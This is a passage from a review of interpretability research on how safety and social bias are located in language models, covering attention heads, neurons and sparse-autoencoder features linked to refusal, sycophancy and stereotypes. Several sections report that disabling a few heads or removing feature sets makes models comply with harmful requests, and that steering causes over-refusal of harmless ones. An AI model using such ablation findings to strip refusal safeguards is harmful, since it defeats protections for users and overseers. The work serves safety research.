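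However, both scores come from BeaverTails, whose questions are meant to provoke harmful answers. Refusing such questions is usually both safer and less helpful, so some trade-off is almost guaranteed. The experiment shows that the shared neurons influence how a model balances safety and helpfulness on these questions, but not that they make a safe model worse at ordinary tasks.

### Attention heads

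In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim about attention heads. They scored each head by how much disabling it changed the model's response to harmful requests. One version of the score used next-token probabilities for a single request, and another used the final layer's activations over a set of requests.

Llama 2 7B Chat has 1,024 attention heads. Disabling a single head usually made almost no difference, but for a few heads the effect was large. When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring head for each harmful request, average compliance rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, another model built on Llama 2, it rose from 27% to 55%. Disabling safety heads in Llama 2 only slightly lowered its scores on five ordinary reasoning and comprehension tests.

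Disabling three heads, which contain about 0.018% of the model's parameters, led to 72% compliance. Chen's neuron method changed about 5% of the parameters and led to 64%, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method locates safety more precisely. But parameter counts are a poor measure of precision, because a single head's output can affect every later layer.

The choice of heads also depends on how they are disabled. One method made a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, and the other shrank its output to almost nothing. The two methods' ten highest-scoring heads barely overlapped. When heads were chosen using a whole set of requests, equal attention raised compliance by 58 to 72 points, while shrinking the output changed it by at most three.

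Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads matter because they pick out harmful content in a request. But a head forced to spread its attention equally still adds an unusual mixture of information to the residual stream, and this misleading input may cause some of the effect. Shrinking the output of the same heads that the equal-attention method selected would help to separate the two explanations.

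The safety heads seem to depend heavily on pretraining. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, which have the same base model, shared many safety heads. Llama 2 Chat also remained nearly as safe when the researchers replaced its attention weights with those of the base model. This fits Chen's result if the heads already carry relevant information before safety training, and the training mainly changes how later feed-forward blocks use it. Neither study tested this explanation.

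### The cost of raising a refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make a model safer by strengthening an SAE feature. They studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, using an SAE with 24,576 features at its sixth layer. They found fewer than 100 candidate features that were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal. They then strengthened candidates one at a time on 250 test questions and chose the one that affected refusals most strongly and consistently.

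In the main experiment, they held this feature at a fixed value throughout each reply. The table compares two settings with the unmodified model and with a written instruction to consider safety. All figures are percentages. The attacks in the third column build up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Gradual attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
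|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 55.9 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Written instruction | 69.5 | 29.4 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

Steering greatly increased refusals of harmful requests, but at the higher setting the model also refused two thirds of the harmless ones, and its MMLU score fell to 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The written instruction stopped more of the gradual attacks than either steering setting and had little effect on general ability.

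The researchers found no refusals among the answers, so over-refusal does not explain the lower benchmark scores. They suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. But in their own comparison, raising a feature for Western philosophy reduced scores at least as much in some tests, and led the model to credit the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A simpler explanation may be that forcing almost any feature to a high value on every token does similar damage.

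Llama 3.1 8B also had substantially lower benchmark scores. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, but its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and its GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

Steering some features causes fewer side effects than steering others, and researchers can partly predict which. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how much it disturbed other features. Statistics available before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles others, predicted both to some extent, but the most useful statistics differed between models. Selecting features by these statistics improved both measures in GPT-2 small, only consistency in Pythia 70M and only disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan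 did not choose features for their role in refusal, so it is unclear how much this method would help with safety.

### Features that become active when others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sets of SAE features whose removal made the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Across 861 requests, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. With these features removed, Gemma gave harmful answers to 33% of requests and Llama to 70%. Removing the same number of random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

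Many of the selected features (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the other selected features, the number of harmful answers fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama, even though removing an inactive feature should have no effect. The inactive features evidently became active once others were removed, and helped the model refuse. An earlier study called this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

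Compensation of this kind is a serious problem for single-component tests because a feature, like neuron A in the invented example, can contribute to refusal even if removing it alone changes nothing. Compensation may also explain why O'Brien's way of choosing features transferred poorly. When Prakash and colleagues adapted the first step of that method and removed the resulting features, Gemma gave harmful answers to at most 10% of requests and Llama to at most 7%. The tests also differ in what they measure, since a feature that can trigger a refusal may not be necessary for one.

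It is less certain that the reserve features represent refusal. In Llama, 74% of them activated on fixed system tokens, nearly always the beginning-of-text token. About 31% had automatic descriptions that mentioned punctuation or programming. Raising their activations on harmless questions sometimes made Gemma call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it, but strong steering can produce strange replies for other reasons. The features' apparent links to kinds of harm were also weak, since human annotators agreed with only 13% of the activation-based labels. A different SAE might also give a different list of features.

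### Whether different searches find the same parts

None of these studies establishes how the neurons, heads and features relate to one another. A more basic question is whether a method finds the same parts when the harmful examples change. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying four published methods to ten datasets of harmful requests and measuring the overlap across all ten results with an extended Jaccard index.

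| Components | Overlap across ten datasets | Overlap after removing components also important for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, ranked by effect on training loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Individual weights, ranked by effect on output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights of low-rank adapters | 0.01–0.39 in the two models with reported figures | 0.001–0.08 |

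They could not reproduce the fourth method, which looks for whole layers. They conclude that current techniques do not find a stable safety region that is independent of the dataset.

Their measure is strict because it counts a component as shared only if all ten searches find it. Suppose each search returns 100 neurons, 90 found by every search and ten found by no other. Any two searches would agree on 90 of their 100 neurons, but the overlap across all ten would be 90 out of 190 distinct neurons, or 0.47. The first column is therefore compatible with a fairly stable core. The second column is stronger evidence against the idea of safety neurons, because it suggests that much of this core also processes harmless requests.

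Chen's 95% overlap is consistent with these results because it came from retraining with new random seeds, not from changing the harmful examples. The methods also define neurons differently, and the method that Li and colleagues tested includes rows and columns of attention weights in its definition.

### Whether they survive further fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a safe model could try to protect its safety components, but only if they stay in the same place. The method in *NeST* (2026) relies on them doing so. It limits safety training to selected neurons and can restore refusals in fine-tuned versions by training the corresponding neurons. The method in *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeats the search for safety neurons during fine-tuning, because an earlier list becomes outdated. It then suppresses the neurons it finds, so that the model learns to spread the safety signal over others.

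The same neurons can also remain in place but respond less. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used probes to select neurons that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, then followed them through 600 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data. The neurons' activations fell while harmful compliance rose. The weaker activations may not have caused the compliance, because the fine-tuning also changed other parts of the models. The result is consistent with Cao's finding that the harm signal survives harmless fine-tuning, since weaker activations can still separate the two kinds of request.

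Fine-tuning can also change far more than a few neurons. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examined guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning them on harmless data shifted their representations of safety in every layer beyond 65% of the models' depth.

Training partly determines how concentrated the safety components are. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary chat models depend heavily on a small share of their neurons for refusal. Models trained to refuse by several routes depended somewhat less on such neurons, and removing them lowered these models' accuracy on ordinary tasks more than it did in the other models.

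### Training against sycophancy

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether reducing a model's sycophancy, rather than strengthening refusal directly, would make it refuse more harmful requests. Their hypothesis resembles the over-compliance explanation of H-neurons. They used three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

To find a feature for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or validation, the researchers had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to 1,400 requests. They chose the SAE feature whose activation differed most, on average, between the two. One of the seven kinds of request was harmful, so the feature partly reflects the behaviour that the study later measures. Adding the feature's direction while the 2B model wrote turned 87.7% of its independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4%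 of its sycophantic answers independent.

The researchers then trained the models to imitate 1,000 sycophantic answers, mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. During this training they added β units of the sycophancy direction to the residual stream, and afterwards they removed it. The addition already supplies part of what the training demands, so the weights should learn less of it. In the study's simplified model, the weights' contribution to sycophancy changes by

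−β × w / (w + ρ)

compared with training without the addition, where w is the pressure to fit the answers and ρ is the resistance to changing the weights. If w is three times ρ, adding four units means that the weights learn three fewer.

This worked for sycophancy. The 35B model gave 345 sycophantic answers out of 400 after ordinary training and 131 after training with β = 5. At small strengths, the chosen feature had a clearer effect than three random ones in every model. But direct refusals in the 35B model rose only from 237 to 242 of 296 harmful requests. In the 2B model they fell by 7.1 percentage points, and random features could match or exceed the chosen feature's effect on refusals.

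Wang and colleagues then repeated the 296 requests, adding pressure by ending each with a short appeal to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and a demand for a direct answer. For this test they used models trained with stronger additions, from β = 10 to β = 80. The table gives the number of refusals.

| Model | Training | Refused without pressure | Refused under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
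| 2B | None | 124 | 193 |
| 2B | Sycophantic answers | 124 | 170 |
| 2B | The same, with the feature added | 224 | 222 |
| 9B | None | 258 | 269 |
| 9B | Sycophantic answers | 232 | 194 |
| 9B | The same, with the feature added | 227 | 237 |
| 35B | None | 263 | 272 |
| 35B | Sycophantic answers | 238 | 190 |
| 35B | The same, with the feature added | 254 | 268 |

Adding the feature produced 43 to 78 more refusals under pressure than ordinary sycophancy training. The rise in refusals doesn't exactly match the fall in harmful compliance, because repetitive or unclear replies count as neither refusal nor compliance. Among requests that both trained versions had refused directly, compliance under pressure fell by 12.6 percentage points in the 2B model, 12.2 in the 9B model and 23.0 in the 35B model, with margins of error that exclude zero.

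Most of this benefit came from repairing damage that the experiment itself had caused. Only the 2B model ended up refusing more under pressure than before any training, and its direct refusals also rose by 100. It may simply have become more likely to refuse any request, which a test on harmless requests could reveal. The untrained models also refused more often with the appeals than without them, so the added text did more than apply pressure.

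It is also unclear whether the improvement under pressure depends on the sycophancy feature. Models trained with the feature's direction subtracted behaved much like those given ordinary sycophancy training, but the subtractions were at least 20 times weaker than the additions. Random features at the same strengths would be a better control, especially since strong random additions reduced sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the chosen feature did.

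## Gender stereotypes traced through GPT-2 and Llama 2

Researchers began looking for the components behind social bias in 2020, before any of the work on hallucination and refusal described so far. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied GPT-2, a family of early language models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22% and "he" about 3%. The researchers wanted to know which parts of the model make "she" more likely after "nurse".

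### Causal mediation on one sentence

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches that they treat with aspirin, which may affect the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator. In a language model, the cause is a change to the prompt and the mediator is a component.

For jobs stereotyped as female, Vig and colleagues measured the odds

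y = P(he) / P(she)

and for jobs stereotyped as male they swapped the pronouns. Odds below 1 mean that the model prefers the stereotyped pronoun. They then replaced the job with a word of the opposite gender, in this case "man". Let y(man, nurse) be the odds when the prompt contains "man" but the component keeps its activation from the run on "nurse". The three effects are

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

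direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The indirect effect is the part of the change that passes through the component. Measuring it is a form of activation patching, with a ratio in place of a difference. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Word in the prompt | Component's activation taken from | P(he) | P(she) | Odds of "he" |
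|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| man | man | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| man | nurse | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |
| nurse | man | 24% | 32% | 0.75 |

Changing the word multiplies the odds by 16, so the total effect is 16 − 1 = 15. The direct effect is 3.5/0.25 − 1 = 13 and the indirect effect is 0.75/0.25 − 1 = 2. In a nonlinear network, the direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total, but for GPT-2's attention heads they nearly did.

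A large total effect is not by itself evidence of a stereotype. In GPT-2, changing "nurse" to "man" raised the odds of "he" over "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 93. A model with even odds after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12, because any competent model prefers "he" after "man". The method may therefore pick out components that carry all kinds of gender information, including gender that is part of a word's meaning.

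### Where the effect lies in GPT-2

To study attention, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention heads. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads had as much effect as patching all 144, partly because many of the others reduce the effect. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12 layers.

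Of the three most influential heads, one attended from the pronoun to the stereotyped candidate, one to the words just after that candidate, and one to the other candidate. These heads seem to help the model work out whom a pronoun refers to, which it has to do in most texts, whether or not a stereotype is involved.

The researchers also patched what they called neurons, which are single numbers in the residual stream at the job word, not feed-forward neurons. They used 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 jobs. In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of these numbers reproduced the full effect, and 57% of that group came from the starting vector and the first layer. The small percentage is not very surprising, because overwriting all 768 numbers in the starting vector, about 8% of the total, is the same as changing the word and so must reproduce the full effect.

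Patching individual activations had tiny effects. In GPT-2 small, these separate effects summed to 4.0, but patching all the activations together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but some of it follows from measuring each effect as a proportional change in the odds. Two components that each double the odds have separate effects of 1 and a joint effect of 3. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to about 54, roughly half the observed figure.

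The location also depended on which outcome the researchers measured. When they replaced the job with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect was spread across all the layers. They infer that GPT-2 had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

The heads' location also depended on the sentences and the method. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 small for heads using sentences like "The nurse said that". Five heads ranked in the top ten under all three of their search methods, and most of the selected heads were in the final layers rather than the middle ones. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference from the 2020 study to the dataset. The intervention may also explain some of it, because they replaced the heads' outputs, whereas the 2020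 study changed only where the heads attended. Fine-tuning only the selected components reduced gender bias with less damage to general language modelling than fine-tuning the whole model.

### Scoring the connections between components

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied connections instead of components in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each connection, called an edge, carries the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one. The researchers scored each edge by how much patching its activation changed L, a measure of bias. Llama 2 has about 1.6 million edges by their count, too many to test one at a time, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates every score from two runs of the model and one gradient calculation.

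The prompts were sentences such as "Afghan people are so", with 224 nationalities, and "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", with 320 professions. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with "Emirati" as the nationality or "broadcaster" as the profession, words for which the models had shown little bias. L was the total probability of positive words (for nationality) or male words (for gender) among the ten most likely next words. An edge that helps the model produce any positive adjective could therefore score highly, whatever the nationality.

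Chandna and colleagues describe the bias as highly localised, but their results only partly support this. The important edges lay mainly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 Large, and in layers 0 to 11, 30 and 31 of Llama 2, which are 14 of its 32 layers. Reducing L by 90% also required the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and the top 60% in GPT-2 Large. These appear to be shares of all edges, which would mean more than 600,000 edges in Llama 2.

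The edges for nationality and gender hardly overlapped. Even adding "As expected," to the start of the sentence produced a largely different set of nationality edges. The gender edges were more stable across two differently worded sentences.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the works of Shakespeare, which have nothing to do with the test prompts. The models' bias did not change, but their top-ranked edges changed noticeably in all three. Either the models had begun to produce the same bias through different edges, or the ranking is unreliable. Repeating the search on fresh prompts in the original models would show how much the ranking varies without fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* gives reason to expect a lot of variation. In GPT-2 small, an edge's causal effect differed widely from one input to the next even when computed exactly, and attribution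 patching added further error.

Finally, Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2. They then tested the models on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on finding the names of people, places and organisations. The table gives the percentage change for each of two sentence patterns.

| Model | Edges selected for | Bias | Grammar judgements | Named entities |
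|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality | −35.9, −30.4 | −22.6, −18.1 | −20.4, −12.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | Gender | −21.9, −19.9 | −0.7, −2.6 | −2.7, −2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality | +8.9, −71.3 | −3.1, −4.7 | −6.0, −3.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | Gender | −2.9, −1.2 | −6.4, −10.0 | −0.2, −1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Nationality | −9.2, −35.4 | −2.1, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gender | −28.8, −25.0 | −5.7, −7.1 | −6.3, −3.9 |

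The figures give mixed support to the researchers' conclusion that reducing bias harms general ability because the same edges serve other tasks. In Llama 2, replacing the activations on one set of nationality edges reduced bias by 35% with almost no loss of general ability. In GPT-2 Large, doing the same to the gender edges lowered grammar performance by more than it reduced bias. The researchers also did not test random edges. For the grammar test, the replacement activations came from sentences in which "XYZ" stood in for every noun, and feeding those into almost any set of edges might confuse a model about grammar.

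### Localised, unstable and entangled

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, October 2026) used the same method to test for a broader kind of bias, whether models write more warmly about "us" than about "them", and included random edges. It added Llama 3 8B to the three earlier models. The prompts combined 165 identities with four sentence patterns, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and a matching version with "They". The score was the probability of happy words minus that of unhappy words among the most likely next words, using a published list of word ratings.

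One problem is that the search found edges that respond to the identity, not to the contrast between "us" and "them". To find edges, the researchers compared each prompt with a copy in which "abc" replaced the identity while the pronoun stayed the same. They had also prepared copies that swapped "we" for "they", but preferred the first kind because small sets of edges reproduced its results better. On the next-word score as defined, completions were also slightly more positive after "they" than after "we" in all four models (0.267 against 0.233 in Llama 3), unless the researchers reversed the sign for the "they" prompts. In 30-token continuations, completions were more positive after "we", as expected.

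The main evidence for "localised" is that removing the top 5% of edges lowered the attribution score by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3. But this score is the sum of the estimates used to rank the edges, not the model's behaviour. Replacing the activations on the top 1% of edges had a much smaller effect on the bias itself:

| Model | Fall in bias, top 1% of edges | Fall in bias, random edges | Bias missed by the top 30 edges ("we" prompts) |
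|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 64% |

The last column, calculated from the study's scores, shows how much of the bias disappeared when the researchers kept only the 30 highest-scoring edges. These edges mattered two to four times as much as random ones, so the ranking is informative. In the two Llama models, replacing ten times as many edges had almost no additional effect, which leaves most of the measured bias unexplained.

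The important edges also lay in different layers from those that Chandna's team had found with the same method.

| Model | Layers for nationality and gender (Chandna and colleagues) | Layers for "us" and "them" (Prama and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2–6 | From about 4, most at 8–9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 9, 10, 20, 34, 35 | From about 18, most near 25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–11, 30–31 | 16–23, most near 20 |

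The two studies tested different biases and represented the network as different graphs, with about 1.6 million edges for Llama 2 in one and 0.54 million in the other. Both scored the positive words that follow the name of a group, but the layers they identified in Llama 2 do not overlap.

The claim that these edges are "unstable" has better support. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after fine-tuning on Shakespeare. For the "we" prompts, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of them and Llama 2 kept 2%. For the "they" prompts, GPT-2 Large kept 10%. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama 3 kept none of its edges for "we" prompts but 84% of those for both kinds of prompt combined. These figures may vary so much partly because of the cut-off, since 300 edges are less than 0.1% of the total in the Llama models and small changes in score can push many edges off the list.

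The evidence that bias is "entangled" with general abilities is that replacing activations on the bias edges also harmed performance on other tasks. In Llama 3, replacing activations on the top 1% of edges lowered scores by 21% on grammar judgements and by 54% on a test of common-sense sentence endings. Replacing them on random edges lowered scores by nearly as much (19% and 50%) and harmed ordinary text prediction more. The experiment therefore shows that overwriting thousands of edges badly damages a model, but not that the bias edges are more closely tied to general abilities than other edges are.

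### Concentrated but not separable

A behaviour can depend on very few components and still be impossible to remove without damaging other behaviours. Suppose one component of a model reads a gender signal g from the noun and adds 5g to the log odds of "she" over "he". Suppose also that g is 0.8 for "woman" and 0.4 for "nurse", and that nothing else affects the pronoun.

| Component | Odds of "she" after "woman" | Odds of "she" after "nurse" |
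|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55 | 7.4 |
| Halved | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Removed | 1 | 1 |

All the bias passes through one component, so a search would find that component, and ablating it would remove both the bias and the model's association of "woman" with "she". The stereotype differs from the words' actual meaning only in how strongly each noun sets the gender signal. The model stores that strength separately for every noun, so the difference is not concentrated in one place.

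Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested for this kind of sharing in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. They built factual prompts, in which gender follows from a word's meaning ("The sister is nice, isn't"), and matching stereotyped prompts, in which it follows from a stereotype ("The nurse is nice, isn't"). They extracted the smallest circuits that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each kind. In Llama, the circuit for naming a stereotyped person's gender fully reproduced the model's performance on naming a gender from a pronoun. Circuits for factual prompts also worked well on stereotyped ones.

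The researchers next ablated feed-forward neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The table gives Llama's average probabilities in per cent. The neutral answer is a word such as "person" or "they".

| Neurons at zero | Stereotyped: expected gender | Stereotyped: opposite gender | Stereotyped: neutral | Factual: expected gender | Factual: opposite gender | Factual: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
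| 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 26.4 | 10.0 | 90.1 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

Ablating 50 neurons took more probability from the stereotyped answer than from the factual one, which looks like a success in the first column alone. But the lost probability went to the neutral answer rather than the other gender. The odds of the stereotyped gender against its opposite, calculated from these averages, fell only from 2.3 to 2.0, while the odds for factual prompts halved, from 12.8 to 6.5. A neutral answer is welcome after "nurse" but wrong after "sister", so a benchmark that tests only stereotypes would miss the damage to factual answers.

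This is better evidence of entanglement than a general loss of ability would be, because it identifies the particular knowledge that shares neurons with the stereotypes. But it doesn't prove that stereotypes and factual gender are inseparable, because neurons often respond to several things at once, and researchers have looked for SAE features that might separate them. The ablation also had little effect on StereoSet, an established test of stereotypes. The probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, which is within the margin of error.

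### From templates to chat models

Most of these experiments measured next-word predictions after short, fixed English phrases in models without chat training. Vig and colleagues warn in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the conference version of their study, that a limited set of templates cannot cover every form of gender bias and that their conclusions may not hold in other languages. Gender circuits can also differ between models of similar size. In the middle layers, the circuits that Veloso and Schütze found ran mainly through attention heads in Llama and mainly between feed-forward blocks in OLMo.

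The measure does not always work on chat models. *Guilt by Association* (2026) studies how associated concepts shift a model towards one gender. It found that chat models gave gendered words almost no probability at the position tested, probably because the chat template moves that probability to formatting tokens. The study therefore used the measure only on base models.

Some evidence suggests that biases and their components survive chat training. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that instruction tuning partly reduced bias, but the remaining bias correlated strongly with the bias in the base models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined a different fault, in which a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading cue in the prompt. The attention heads involved already existed before chat training. Comparing the base and chat models in chat format made the fault seem to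 arise later than it did, because four of the six base models could barely answer questions in that format. Neither study shows that the heads and edges found in GPT-2 have counterparts in a current chat model.

Chat models can also refuse to answer, which a pronoun test on GPT-2 does not measure. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts across seven kinds of task. When asked to choose between groups for a role or a resource, GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time, and every choice it made followed the stereotype. On sentence completion it refused 1.6% of the time, and 57% of its answers were stereotyped, where 50% would mean no preference. When asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotyped option in only 16% of its answers.

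Kumar and colleagues, of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, argue that safety training hides stereotypes on obvious tests of bias but leaves them intact elsewhere. GPT-5.4-mini does not fit that account well, because its answers were more stereotyped on the obvious test. Its results do show that a model's bias can vary widely between tasks. A component that controls whether a model writes "he" or "she" after a job title may therefore have little influence on how a chat model judges a job applicant or a patient, so researchers would have to test its effect on those decisions directly.

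## Turning social-bias features up and down

SAE features are often more specific than neurons, so they might let developers turn down a stereotype without losing factual knowledge that relies on the same neurons. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early test of this idea on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers steered with 29 features, one at a time, and measured the effects on bias and general ability.

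### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers picked the features from the millions that an SAE had found in Claude's residual stream. Most had labels about age, gender, race, disability or politics, such as "gender bias awareness". Others concerned neutrality, agreement or refusal, and one was for Asian food. The researchers steered throughout the prompt and the reply, and varied the strength (the "steering factor") from −20 to 20.

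They measured bias with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a multilingual version. A grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the question asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and the stereotyped answer is "the grandfather". Another version of the question adds that the grandson was struggling, which makes "the grandson" correct.

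General ability held up at steering factors between −5 and 5. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows the effect on a single prompt, which asked Claude to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it talked about elementary school teachers instead.

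The table shows changes within the moderate range. Anthropic gives them as percentages, which appear to be percentage points.

| Feature turned up | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias on BBQ | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias on BBQ | +13 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Age bias on BBQ | −17 |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Disability bias on BBQ | −7 |
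| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |

Some features had the effects their labels suggest, but the "gender bias awareness" feature increased gender bias and had a larger effect on age bias. The abortion feature changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did.

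Prompting can have off-target effects too. When Durmus and colleagues prompted Claude to hold a generally supportive view of abortion, it gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.5% when they prompted it to hold a generally opposed view. People's opinions on the two issues tend to be correlated, and a model trained on their writing probably learns the correlation. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias can reduce or increase others, with religion the most affected.

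The numbers are noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also compared 29 features on nine kinds of bias, which gives 261 chances to find a striking result. The most promising finding is that two features, "multiple perspectives and balance" and "neutrality and impartiality", tended to lower all nine kinds of bias. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ.

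### What a feature's label describes

The label and the effect of a feature can differ because an SAE has a second vector for each feature besides its direction f. This vector, e, determines how strongly the feature is active:

strength a = σ(e·x + c)

The label comes from texts on which a is high, so it describes only what activates the feature. Steering adds αf directly, whatever the value of a. For a small push, the change in some output L, such as the probability of a stereotyped answer, is roughly

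change in L ≈ α (g·f)

where g is the gradient of L, which measures how much L responds to a small push in each direction. The gradient depends on the later layers and on the prompt, and the label contains no information about either.

A feature for discussions of gender bias will be active on text that criticises stereotypes, but such text also has to mention them. Turning the feature up may make a model treat an ordinary question as one about gender roles. Anthropic similarly suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender-related bias in its answers.

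*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives features separate input and output scores. Features with high output scores steer much better, while those with high input scores steer relatively poorly even when they look relevant. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak link (rank correlation 0.30) between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered.

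### From an association to a test

Researchers sometimes look for bias in a model's features without changing them. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, studied religion in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. They put religious words into short sentences, such as "This is a church", and recorded the 20 most active features for each. They did the same with words about violence, such as "terrorist" and "bombing", then counted the features that each religion shared with those words.

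Islam shared the most features with violence in every model, between 9% and 22% more than the average for five religions. In Gemma 2 2B it shared 45 features, compared with 37 for the next religions, but in Llama the figures were 12 and 11. The counts for the base version of Gemma 2 9B seem inconsistent, because Islam supposedly shared 22 features with violence although all the religious sentences together activated only 18.

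Simbeck and Mahran also looked for words about crime in the texts that most activate the religious features. Islam had the highest share of matches in the three Gemma models, while Hinduism had the highest in GPT-2 and Llama. The same method linked Islam with the Middle East, and Hinduism and Buddhism with Asia, which mostly reflects where their followers live. An association between features can therefore come from a fact, a stereotype or the subjects that newspapers cover.

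The study did not steer or remove any features, so it doesn't show whether the overlap affects what a model writes about Muslims. Testing that would require removing the shared features and comparing how the model treats people from different religions before and after.

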